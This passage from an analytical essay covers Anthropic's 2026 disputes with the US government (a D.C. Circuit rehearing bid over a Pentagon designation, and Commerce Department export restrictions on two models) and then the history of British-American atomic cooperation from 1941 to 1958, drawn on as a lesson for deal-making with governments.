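On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026)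 predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The surviving designation remains in force until the courts or the government change it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep treating it as an active requirement. The ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

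#### The export restrictions

In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both for all customers, which it said was necessary to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic made the models available again. Anthropic warned investors that similar actions could happen again.

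Here the government was a resource holder because it controlled a legal permission that Anthropic needed and could not get from anyone else. Reuters' account of the prospectus gives Anthropic's reason for disabling the models but not the department's reason for restricting them. Without that reason, an outsider can't judge whether the department had a specific security concern or was adding to the pressure on Anthropic.

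The June export restrictions are not clearly a second hostile act by the same government, because the Pentagon and the Commerce Department may have had different reasons for acting, and the Commerce Department reversed its decision. Lin's finding is much better evidence of hostility than a count of disputes, because she examined the government's motives directly, but it covers only the designation and not the export restrictions.

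### Britain, the United States and the atomic bomb

Britain was ahead in atomic research in the summer of 1941, when a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready within about two years. In October, President Roosevelt suggested working together. Churchill didn't reply until December. A Soviet spy had already passed on the British committee's report, but British officials doubted that the Americans could keep the work secret, and the two projects stayed separate.

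A year later the Americans had spent heavily and overtaken the British. In July 1942 the minister in charge of the British project warned Churchill that Britain would soon have little left to offer. By the end of the year, Roosevelt had agreed to limit what Britain received to information it could use during the war. The Americans stopped sharing results on bomb design, plutonium chemistry and several other subjects.

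The Americans' two main reasons were that they were doing most of the work and that they suspected British officials with links to the chemical company ICI of wanting American knowledge for a profitable industry after the war. The British retaliated by no longer sending scientists to America, and the Americans then stopped sharing anything.

Britain considered building a bomb alone. Its experts estimated that this might take five years and 20,000 workers, so they advised trying the Americans again first. The Americans had meanwhile decided that a few British scientists would be worth having.

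When the two sides met in London in July 1943, Churchill said he had no interest in the commercial uses of atomic energy. Britain wanted its own atomic weapons after the war. His statement about commercial uses addressed a specific American objection, and the final agreement put it in writing. The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) let the American president decide what post-war commercial benefits Britain would get. It also created a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to share out scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement.

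British scientists went to work at Los Alamos and elsewhere, and the exchange of information resumed but was never complete. The agreement provided for "full and effective" exchange in research, but for the design and operation of large plants, only for whatever arrangements seemed necessary to finish the bomb quickly. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, used such gaps to keep information from the British.

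#### After the war

The American suspicion about commerce seems to have been sincere, since exchange resumed once Britain addressed it. The next dispute was harder to settle because the bomb was finished and the United States no longer needed British help. Britain therefore faced the last-period problem described earlier.

In November 1945 President Truman and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed a statement supporting "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. They soon disagreed about what it meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, sets out both positions. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to help with its reactors. He complained that the Americans cooperated on uranium, which benefited them, but not on information, which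 would have benefited Britain. Truman replied that the statement covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it included designs for plutonium plants.

American officials also had reasons beyond self-interest. They were trying to negotiate international control of atomic energy through the United Nations and feared that a new private agreement would undermine the talks. Some worried about helping to build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. The discovery that a British physicist had passed secrets to the Soviet Union made sharing politically harder.

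Congress then passed the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It prohibited sharing "restricted data" with any other country, and British scientists lost access to papers they had written. Congress didn't know about the wartime promises because the Quebec Agreement was secret, and so was a 1944 note in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat. The American copy of that note had been misfiled and lost.

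The American refusals therefore reflected decisions by more than one person. Roosevelt made the wartime promises, Truman narrowly interpreted the 1945 statement he had signed himself, and Congress passed a law without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. Builders who make a deal with one executive or minister also risk having someone else overturn it. They should make sure that whoever has that power knows about the deal, even if that makes the deal harder to reach.

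Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. It also had some leverage, because Britain and the United States were dividing new uranium ore equally, and ore was piling up in Britain while the American programme was short of it. In November 1947, the Americans reopened negotiations, partly to get that ore. Under the arrangement of January 1948, they received most of the available uranium, and the two countries exchanged information in nine agreed areas. Arneson acknowledges that the United States shared less than Britain wanted, and blames the McMahon Act.

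Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. In 1958 Congress amended the Act, and the United States and Britain signed a new agreement to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. By then Britain had shown it could build the weapons without American help, so the American refusal to share no longer kept Britain from having them.
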